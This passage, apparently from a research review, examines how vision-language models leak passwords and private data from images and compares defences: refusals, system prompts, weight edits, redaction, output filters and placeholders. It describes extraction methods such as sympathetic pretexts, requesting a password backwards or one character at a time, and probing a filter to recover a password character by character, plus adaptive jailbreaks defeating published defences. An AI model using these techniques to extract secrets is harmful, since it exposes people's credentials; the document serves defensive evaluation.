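| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues tested SAUCE on 50 images per concept. Even with no leaks in 50 images, the true leak rate for a concept could have been as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if there are no leaks and about 4,700 if there is one. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, and an operator who adjusts the edit after a leak needs to test it again on new screenshots.

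The error bars that researchers usually report, calculated from $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, are no help here because they have zero width when the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether commercial models reveal private data in images, uses Wilson intervals. When a model leaked nothing on 25 real screenshots, the paper reported a possible leak rate of up to 13.3%.

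These formulas also assume independent trials. Asking 30 questions about each of 100 screenshots produces 3,000 answers, but the answers about one screenshot are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to screenshots like those in the test, and an attacker looks for unusual ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who knows where to look may find one immediately.

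### The same question, asked again

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a user who repeats a question can get a different answer. Many evaluations, including all of Steinberg and Gal's tests of text removal, switch this randomness off and always take the most probable word. This gives one fixed answer per question, which can't show how often a model would leak suppressed content in normal use.

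Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the risk for language models whose developers have tried to make them forget something. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question leak, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

If 2 of 200 answers leak, for example, a single answer has a 1% chance of leaking, but a user who asks 20 times has a 19% chance of seeing a leak.

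In tests on facts about fictional authors, one forgetting method had a leak score of 0.049 for a single answer and 0.602 for the worst of 128 answers. Much of this rise may be guessing, because the score of a model that had never seen the facts also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622. Random strings are better test material than facts or objects because they rule out this explanation. A model has practically no chance of guessing a password of ten random characters in 128 tries.

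*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for text that language models have memorised from their training data. In all but one setting, 3 to 20 random answers were enough to extract more passages than the single most probable answer. Neither study involved images.

### Which scores hide a leak?

Knowing part of a password can be enough to find the rest. If an attacker is missing three characters of a random alphanumeric password and knows their positions, 62³ = 238,328 possibilities remain. A login page that locks after ten attempts would still stop almost every attacker, but one who has stolen the site's password database can often try all the possibilities within seconds.

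Wang and colleagues count partial disclosures as safe and acknowledge that this makes their leak rates too low. In one example, Grok-4 gave seven of the nine digits of a US Social Security number in the right order. Only about 3,000 of the billion possible numbers fit that answer.

Text matching can be too lenient and too strict at the same time. The table compares exact matching with Steinberg and Gal's lenient matching on four made-up answers about the password Tulip-4471. Lenient matching accepts fragments and ignores capitals and punctuation. The last column assumes that the attacker knows the password's length and what kind of mistake the answer contains.

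| Answer | Lenient match | Exact match | Passwords left to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I shouldn't share this, but it reads Tulip-4471" | Leak | Leak | 1 |
| "tulip-4471" | Leak | No leak | 32 |
| "Tulip-4477" | No leak | No leak | 940 |
| "Tulip" | Leak | No leak | 7.7 billion |

The number of passwords left to try is closest to what an attacker cares about, and testers can compute it because they know the password. They could report the share of screenshots for which an attacker recovers the exact password and the share for which fewer than a billion candidates remain. A random ten-character alphanumeric password falls below that threshold once five characters and their positions are known. Testers should also combine the fragments from all 20 answers, since a user can ask for the beginning in one question and the end in another.

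Scores that measure similarity in meaning are much worse for this purpose. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that two common similarity scores could be high for factually wrong answers, because most of the sentence matched. If the real password is Tulip-4471, the answer "The password is Maple-9023" means nearly the same as the correct one but reveals nothing about the characters. A score can also be low when the password has leaked, because a transcript of a whole page may have little in common with the password it contains.

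A search for refusal phrases misses answers that print the secret and then warn about it. Asking another model whether an answer is safe can also be misleading. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about a defence. The review recommends using several judges and having people check a sample.

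For passwords, a program can compare each answer with the known string, but people still need to read a sample, because a model might spell the password out in words or write it backwards. Wang and colleagues' automatic labels agreed with a manual review in 97 of 100 cases. That is good enough to measure a leak rate of 40%, but a scorer must miss almost no leaks to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%.

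### What happened to defences that passed their first tests

Many defences against adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong label, looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year's ICLR conference, all described in their papers as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that standard attacks use to find harmful changes, but those changes still existed. Attacks adapted to each of the seven reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the other.

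One of the other two defences, which trains the classifier on attacked images, still classified 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, in line with what its developers had claimed.

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a list of common mistakes, with ways to tell a strong defence from a broken attack. For example, an attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. They warn that the list is not sufficient on its own. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen more defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, though no single strategy would have worked against all of them.

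In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for twelve defences of language models. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, others to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over the model. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The success rate against one defence rose from 2% to 96%, and the most resistant of four detectors let 71% of attacks through.

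More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences, and together they solved every challenge. The researchers compared the participants with automated search on a subset of these challenges. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not that every attacker would have enough computing power to break them. None of the twelve defences was a visual feature edit tested on a password, but an operator has no good reason to expect suppression to be an exception.

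Later studies with smaller budgets found smaller gaps. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the best defence let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks and 45.0% of attacks by someone with ten attempts. The defence still helped, since the same attacker succeeded 74.3% of the time against the unprotected model. On a sample of 100 requests, the fixed set defeated the defence on 11, an attacker who never saw the model's replies on 41, and one who did see them on 48. Most of the increase therefore came from trying more than once, which any user can do.

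### A test for password suppression

No published experiment has tested password suppression this way, but such a test is feasible. After the operator had finalised the edit, the testers would generate at least 3,000 screenshots, each with a new random string. They would vary the font, text size, colours and layout, because *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that models' performance on text in images depends on how the text is rendered. The images should include login forms, terminal windows, chat messages and photographed notes, along with some real screenshots containing invented passwords. Labels should appear in several languages, since a feature chosen with the English word "password" may not respond to the German "Passwort".

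Each page would come in four versions: with the label and the string, with only the string, with only the label, and with neither. A leak from the version with only the string would suggest that the edit depends on the label. The versions without a string would show whether the edit damages harmless pages.

The testers would ask 20 questions about each screenshot, some of them repeated word for word, with the model's normal randomness on. They should also vary the wording. When Wang and colleagues changed the reason a user gave for wanting private data read aloud, one model's leak rate fell from 86.5% to 38.5%. Twenty questions about each of 3,000 screenshots would produce 60,000 answers, but the testers would still calculate the bound using the screenshot as the unit.

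Testers should also ask the unedited model the same questions. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against hidden instructions, a standard attack succeeded against one unprotected model only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect. For passwords, only screenshots that the unedited model can read should count towards the 3,000. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features would show whether the choice of features matters.

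The edit must also work with only the information it would have in normal use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one defence had a significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the researchers let the defence read during scoring. A password test would be unrealistic in the same way if the testers told the edit where the password was. Kravets and colleagues did this for objects, using hand-drawn boxes to show the edit where they were.

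The operator also needs a simple alternative to compare against, such as software that finds likely passwords and blacks them out before the model receives the image. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five defences that protect training data and found that none could compete with a well-tuned standard method. Earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten, partly because they didn't look at the most vulnerable records. Password testers should likewise report results for the worst font, layout and language, and each of these groups needs its own bound. Splitting 3,000 clean screenshots evenly among ten languages leaves 300 for each, which is only enough for a bound of 1% per language.

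The testers would also give every version of the system ordinary tasks on the same kinds of pages: reading an invoice total, filling in a form, summarising an email and describing a login page to a blind user. They would count invented details and nonsense as failures, so that a model that can no longer read doesn't get a perfect security score.

Finally, outside testers would receive the model, the edit and a full description of both, and would try to recover new passwords within an agreed amount of time and computing power. If $L_{i,a}$ is 1 when method $a$ recovers password $i$ and 0 otherwise, the result to report is

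$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a L_{i,a},$$

the share of passwords that at least one method recovered. Two methods that each recover a different 5% of the passwords give 10%, although neither does better than 5% by itself. The fixed questions belong in this count as well, because in *AutoDojo* the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the standard one.

If the claim covers stored image tokens, the outside testers need access to them too. The operator would have to repeat the whole test after retraining the autoencoder or changing the vision encoder.

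## Do refusal, instructions or redaction protect passwords better?

A model can't leak a password it never receives. Redaction blacks out the password before the model receives the image, and some systems have separate software type the password instead. Both have an advantage over every method that relies on how the model behaves, including feature suppression. The hard part of redaction is finding the password, and in the test closest to this problem, the best tool missed about one secret in twelve. Refusals and instructions take less work and are very effective in some models, but an instruction that worked very well in one model had no effect on another in the same test.

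### How readily models read out passwords

In early 2026, Wang and colleagues tested four commercial models on 500 computer-generated pictures of sticky notes. Each note showed one piece of invented private data, and 75 of them showed a random password. The user claimed that they had written the note and couldn't read their own handwriting. The table gives the share of notes that each model transcribed in full. The last column gives the results when the operator had added a standing instruction to protect private data.

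| Model | All private data | Passwords | PINs | API keys | All, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 74.4% | 65.3% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% | 62.7% | 63.2% | 55.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 5.3% | 29.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 77.2% | 0% | 0% |

Grok-4 never transcribed a complete password, but it read out most four-digit PINs. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all passwords but read out every date of birth. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained some models to refuse particular formats, such as long random strings, rather than to recognise secrets in general. If so, a password made of ordinary words could be less safe than the random ones in this test. Grok-4's 0% rate for passwords comes from only 75 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 3.9%. The scoring program also counted partial transcriptions as safe.

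In 331 of its 372 leaks, Claude 4 wrote out the secret and then advised the user to be careful with it. The scoring program therefore checked for the secret before it checked for signs of refusal. In the opposite order, it would have reported a leak rate of about 28% instead of 74.4%. The warning doesn't help when another program reads the answer, because that program still receives the password.

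The user in this test already had the image, so the results matter mainly for assistants that can open files their users can't.

A user can also make a model more likely to transcribe a note by changing the story. Wang and colleagues tried three stories on 96 of the notes, covering all eight kinds of data. GPT-5.2 transcribed 36.5% for the user with bad handwriting, 53.1% for a "data owner" who needed the information for compliance, and 72.9% for a user with a visual impairment. For the same three stories, Gemini-3 Flash transcribed 54.2%, 72.9% and 83.3%, while Grok-4 transcribed 18.8% each time. An attacker will use whichever story works best. But blind users do need help reading notes, so a model that refused this request more often would also refuse more honest users.

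(Small differences here may be chance. With the original story, Claude 4 leaked 86.5% of this sample but only 74.4% of the full set.)

Some refusals may depend more on the presence of an image than on the secret in it. When Wang and colleagues gave two of the models the same private data as plain text, GPT-5.2's leak rate rose from 38.2% to 66.7% and Gemini-3 Flash's from 60.6% to 89.6%. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in open models, where attaching a blank image to harmless requests raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-2B from 40.0% to 74.1% and that of Gemma-3-12B from 4.5% to 15.6%. An operator who converts screenshots to text before the model reads them could therefore lose some protection without noticing.

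All four models in the sticky-note test now have successors, and comparable password figures for the models of late 2026 don't seem to be available. The nearest result comes from *PriCBMs* (2026), which asked models to label the kinds of private content in photographs. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused 92.2% of these requests on one collection and 99.2% on another. Labelling is a different task from reading out a password, so these figures don't show that the model would refuse to do the latter. A model that refuses to label private content also can't help an operator find the parts of an image that need redaction.

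### Telling the model to keep secrets

The system prompt, a standing instruction shown in the table's last column, takes almost no effort to add. It eliminated leaks from GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 and nearly eliminated them from Claude 4, but Gemini-3 Flash leaked exactly as often as before.

The instruction did reduce Gemini-3 Flash's leak rate on 24 real images, from 50% to 0%, and it also worked on plain text. The real images included sticky notes as well as screenshots of emails, forms and chats, so the instruction's failure on the computer-generated sticky notes seems to be due to something about their design. An operator who tested only one of these two sets of images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

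The good results also come from an easy test. The researchers asked one question per image, with the models' randomness turned off, and did not report trying the instruction with the other two stories. No one tried to persuade the models to ignore the instruction.

Instructions had even more erratic effects on older open models. *Defeating Cerberus* (Zhang, Akkus and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-NeXT with three language backbones on images of personal data. With the Mistral-7B backbone, a system prompt against disclosing personal data produced no refusals on images of tables. With the two Vicuna backbones, the same approach made the model refuse everything, including harmless questions about other images. Putting the warning in the user's message worked better. Averaged over the three backbones and two kinds of image, the models refused 73.2% of requests for personal data and almost no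 harmless ones.

### Editing the model so that it refuses

Zhang and colleagues wanted a more consistent defense than a prompt, so they changed the model's weights. Their method strengthens the language backbone's representation of something being private, so that the model refuses the request. Like feature suppression, it uses a direction in the model's internal vectors, but it edits only the language backbone, not visual features, and doesn't try to remove the private data.

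To find the direction, they took 2,000 text samples, some with personal data and some without. They put a sentence before each sample that told the model which kind it was. At every layer $l$, they paired samples of the two kinds at random and computed the differences $\Delta_{ij}$ between their internal vectors. They then took the direction along which these differences vary most:

$$v_l = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_{i,j} (v \cdot \Delta_{ij})^2 .$$

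Finally, they changed the weights of some later layers (15 to 25 with Vicuna-7B) according to

$$W_l' = W_l + c\, v_l ,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Taken literally, this adds a vector to a matrix. Since the change applies to each layer's output, it most likely amounts to adding $c\,v_l$ to the internal vector of every token. It adds no computation when the model runs.

The direction separated texts with personal data from texts without it in over 95% of pairs at the best layers. Part of this accuracy could come from differences between the sentences added to each group. Still, a direction learned from text alone changed how the model responded to images, so the backbone evidently represents private data similarly whichever route it arrives by. This helps with models such as Qwen3-VL, in which a password can reach the backbone by several routes.

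The edited models refused 93.3% of requests for personal data on average, with results ranging from 84.5% to 100%. Without any defence, the models refused fewer than 2%. On unrelated images, the edited models refused at most 1.3% of questions. On real scanned documents, they refused 90.5% to 96.5% of questions about private data and 0.5% to 6.5% of other questions. These documents included social security and card numbers, which the researchers had not used to find the direction. Three newer backbones, the largest with 72 billion parameters, also refused more than 90%.

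Addresses were the easiest to protect, with refusal rates of at least 97.1%. The rates were 79.1% to 87.3% for email addresses and 80.4% to 87.6% for phone numbers. (The text of the preprint, *Defeating Cerberus* (2025), gives the lowest email figure as 35%, but its table and the published paper both have 79.1%.) None of the experiments includes results for passwords. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding examples of any rare but crucial type of data when computing the direction, and an operator could do that for passwords.

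The strength $c$ has to fall in a narrow range, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for Mistral-7B. At lower values the model began to answer requests for private data, and at higher values the edit disrupted harmless tasks. One setting worked for all the image collections, so an operator may have to tune $c$ only once per model.

Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, so we don't know how much data the edited models leak. A program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases but did not check whether it contained the private data. An answer that disclosed an address and then warned about privacy could have counted as a success, and most of Claude 4's leaks followed this pattern. Nonsense also counted as refusal. Conversely, some answers counted as failures even though the model had not read the address in the image and had only guessed where the person lived from their face and name.

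The measurement of the edit's effect on harmless questions is also incomplete, because those questions were about images without private data. On a login page, the operator would want the model to explain an error message and refuse only to read out the password. It is unknown whether the edited model can make that distinction.

The paper and its appendices report no attempt to defeat the edit. The closest they come is a list of ten ordinary ways to ask for each type of data, such as "Where does this person live?" Like feature suppression, the edit offers little protection against someone who has the model's internal vectors or the unedited weights.

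### Steering a model to say that it doesn't know

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to make a model abstain when an image doesn't contain the answer. It steers sparse autoencoder features in the backbone. Some of these features are more active when the model correctly abstains, and others when it correctly answers. While the model processes the prompt, the method strengthens the top three abstention features and weakens the top three answering features. A gate makes the edit stronger when the abstention features are already active.

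With Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained on 50.3% of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, up from 33.2%. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%, a loss of about one correct answer in six. Simply instructing the model to abstain when in doubt raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but reduced accuracy on answerable questions to 6.1%. Steering along ordinary directions, without an autoencoder, did almost as well as Dr. No on the researchers' combined score (38.2 against 38.7), so the autoencoder's features added little.

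Dr. No would not protect a visible password, because a question about it has a clear answer in the image. It could help with a side effect of suppression. Models often generate false details when an edit removes an object from their internal vectors, and an output stating that a field's contents are unclear would be safer than one describing a search box. In separate tests, Dr. No helped most when the question didn't fit the image, which resembles asking about a field that the edit has removed. No one has tried combining Dr. No with suppression.

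### Finding the password and blacking it out

Redaction replaces the password's characters in the image with solid colour, so nobody can recover them by rewording the question, or even by using the model's weights and image tokens. The box may still show that there was a secret and roughly how long it was. Redaction protects the password only if the software finds it before the model receives the image.

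Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, tested redaction on 480 generated screens of the kinds where passwords and keys tend to appear, such as terminals, configuration files and logs. They degraded the screens as video compression would and extracted the text with OCR. Their redaction software removed 889 of the 968 secrets and pieces of personal data that OCR had read (91.8%, 95% interval 89.9% to 93.4%). Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, removed 58.1%, and Gitleaks, a scanner for known credential formats, removed 17.9%.

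PerceptFence removed 97.4% of the secrets on three types of screen held out for testing, but it kept only 76.3% of the words that an assistant would need for its task. The results also exclude secrets that the OCR software couldn't read. Those secrets would be gone if the model received the redacted text. But if it received the screenshot with boxes painted over the text that OCR had found, they would still be visible, and a model that reads better than the OCR software could read them.

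Disguised text is much harder to catch. Negi and Beshane separately tested 9,600 cases that used known tricks for hiding text from filters. PerceptFence caught 82.8% of disguised personal numbers, such as phone or card numbers, but only 15.4% of the other cases, of which Presidio caught 23.8%. An image's author could use such tricks to get a secret past the filter. This matters less for a password that the browser or operating system displays in its own font, because a hostile page can't easily rewrite it.

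Other systems find private text directly in the image. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VisShield, a vision-language model trained to output a box around each piece of text that matches a definition in the prompt. Software then fills the box with a colour taken from its corner. On photographs and medical images with printed data added by software, VisShield found 94% to nearly 100% of the private items, depending on the type. On real photographs, its F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, was only 0.70 for phone numbers and 0.72 for names. If misses and false alarms are about equally common, a score of 0.70 means three in ten phone numbers stay visible.

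Passwords are not among the eight types of data that VisShield was trained on. Chen and colleagues tested it on passport numbers, which it wasn't trained on either, and it scored between 0.89 and 0.93 when the prompt included an example. But those passport numbers all had one letter and eight digits. Passwords have no fixed format, so an example would help the model much less. It would have to rely on nearby text such as a "Password" label, which is also the weakness of a feature that tracks the label.

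*WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) introduces WebRedact, a small detector trained on synthetic shopping sites, including partly filled-in forms. It takes 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to check every screenshot. Its average precision was 0.753, against 0.357 for a method that extracts the text first. This measure counts a box as correct if it overlaps the target by half, so a correct box could leave five characters of a ten-character password uncovered.

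#### Hiding only what the task doesn't need

An agent that operates a phone needs to see most of the screen, so blanket redaction can stop it from working. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, decide what to hide from the task. Before a screenshot leaves the phone, a local model works out which app, person or item the task involves. Other software sorts the screen into one of three levels of privacy, splits it into text and images, and masks whatever is private and irrelevant to the task. (The prototype ran these parts on a computer rather than a phone.)

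Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and asked another model what it could infer from the screenshots. A weighted leakage score, where 1 means everything leaked, fell from 0.766 to 0.268 on the tasks the agent completed. In a broader test of 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent's success rate dropped from 66.4% to 55.2%. The protection took 2.3 of each step's 10.8 seconds, plus 5.7 seconds at the start of each task.

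The planted details included health information, messages and photographs, but not passwords. CAPED treats settings pages as public and shows their text by default, so a Wi-Fi password on one would probably go to the remote model. It also treats unrecognised screens as public. The researchers chose this default to keep the agent working and acknowledge that it isn't the cautious option. Most of the remaining leaks came from open-ended tasks, such as finding a recent receipt, in which the agent has to look through private material.

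Blacking out a password doesn't remove hints elsewhere in the image from which a model could infer it. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) addresses this kind of inference in photographs that people want to share. A model lists the clues that could reveal, say, where someone took a picture. The user decides which ones to remove, an image generator paints over them, and the model checks the result for further clues. Removing several kinds of clue from 500 street photographs reduced the share that Gemini-3.1-Pro could place within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 14.6%. Jin and colleagues therefore don't guarantee complete removal. Rechecking the whole edited image would also suit password redaction, since a first pass might cover the login form but miss a sticky note with the password on it.

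### Checking the answer on its way out

An output filter reads the model's answer, or the text that an agent is about to type, and blocks any secret in it. Filters that search for typical formats do poorly with passwords, which have no typical format. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, scans its records for secrets, but its documentation lists passwords among the things the scanner misses. The system stores the content of every model call, so a missed password stays in the record.

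Combining scanners helps but still misses some credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared tools on 194 credentials that real web applications had exposed. Every tool missed 27 of them (13.9%), which turned up only in a manual search. Just two tools, SecretSifter and the language model Claude Opus, found another 79.

A filter works better when the operator has a list of the secrets, for instance from the company's password manager. It can then search for the exact string Tulip-4471 instead of judging whether something looks like a password. This reliably stops accidental copies in a summary or email. But the filter will miss a visitor's password in an uploaded photo, because that password isn't on the list.

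A user can ask for the password backwards, spelled out in words, or one character per answer. The operator could block any answer containing four consecutive characters from a known password. If the password contained "tulip" and a four-digit number, this filter would also block every mention of a tulip and one in 10,000 random four-digit numbers. It wouldn't stop a user who asks for one character at a time.

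The stricter filter also gives attackers a new way to find the password. An attacker can ask the model to repeat some text and see whether the filter blocks it. If it blocks "Tuli", those four characters must occur in a protected password. The attacker can then try "uli" followed by each of the 95 keyboard characters until the filter blocks "ulip", and find the remaining characters the same way. Once the first four characters are known, the other six take at most 570 guesses, and the attacker never has to get the model to read the image. A filter for the whole password confirms only complete guesses, but attackers can keep guessing unless the operator limits the number of attempts.

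PerceptFence redacts the input and then checks the output, so a secret should leak only if both steps miss it. In Negi and Beshane's tests, however, the full system protected no more content than redaction alone. The tests used a fixed stand-in for the assistant, so they give little evidence of how often an output check would catch a real model's mistakes.

### Letting other software type the password

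An agent has to enter a password to log in to a website, but the model doesn't need access to the password. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier system for phone agents that replaces names, phone numbers and other sensitive text with placeholders. When the agent acts on a placeholder, a local program puts the real value back.

The model would see a placeholder such as [PASSWORD_1] and give the command to type it into a certain field. Software outside the model would look up the real password, Tulip-4471, and enter it. No rephrasing of the question would get the password from the model, and someone who copied its internal vectors would find only the placeholder.

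This design also makes redaction easier. If the page shows the password after the software types it, the next screenshot will contain the password. But the software has the exact string and can identify the field it went into, so it can cover that field without needing to detect which text is a password.

The remaining danger is that a hostile page gets the agent to enter the password in the wrong place. This can happen even if the model never receives the password, because a command to type [PASSWORD_1] is enough. The software that replaces this placeholder with the password should therefore check the site's address itself and fill in the password only on a site it belongs to, whatever the model outputs. Negi and Beshane point to CaMeL, a more general design that keeps untrusted content from controlling what an agent does.

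Placeholders work only for secrets that the system already stores. They can't protect a password on a photographed whiteboard or in a stranger's screenshot.

### Where feature suppression could fit in

The table compares the protections using the closest available measurements. They come from different models and tests, so the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Protection | What it stopped | Main cost | Who can get past it |
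|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 35% to 100% of full password transcriptions, depending on the model | Honest users also get refusals | A user who tries several stories |
| System prompt | Nearly all private data leaks in three models, none in a fourth | Little, though some models refuse everything | Someone with an image type on which it fails |
| Zhang and colleagues' weight edit | 93.3% of requests for personal data, counted by refusals | Up to 6.5% of harmless questions about documents | Anyone with the original weights; other attacks untested |
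| Redaction | 91.8% of secrets and personal data that OCR could read | Almost a quarter of useful words on new types of screen | An image author who disguises text |
| Filter for known secrets | Exact copies | The operator must keep a list of secrets | A user who asks for one character at a time |
| Placeholders | Any leak from the model, as long as no image shows the password | Extra software; stored passwords only | A hostile page, if nothing checks the address |
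| Feature suppression | 86.3% to 93.8% of descriptions of ordinary objects and sports; passwords not measured | Invented details | A user who asks for all the text; an image author; anyone with the weights |

For passwords that the system stores, suppression adds little to the protection that placeholders already provide. It could be more useful for passwords in other people's images, as a second layer behind redaction. PerceptFence missed 8.2% of secrets. If suppression hid half of those, the share that got through would fall to 4.1%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because small, blurred or unlabelled passwords are hard for both the redaction software and the visual feature to detect. Suppression would also have to stop the model from transcribing the password, and zeroing a feature for the word "password" probably doesn't do that.

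A "password" feature might be more useful for detection than for suppression. The operator could run a second, stricter round of redaction whenever the feature activates. A false alarm on a "Forgot password?" link would then take some extra time and perhaps cover a few words, whereas suppression might make the model misread the link as something that isn't on the page. An attacker who kept the feature inactive would avoid the second round of redaction but not the first.
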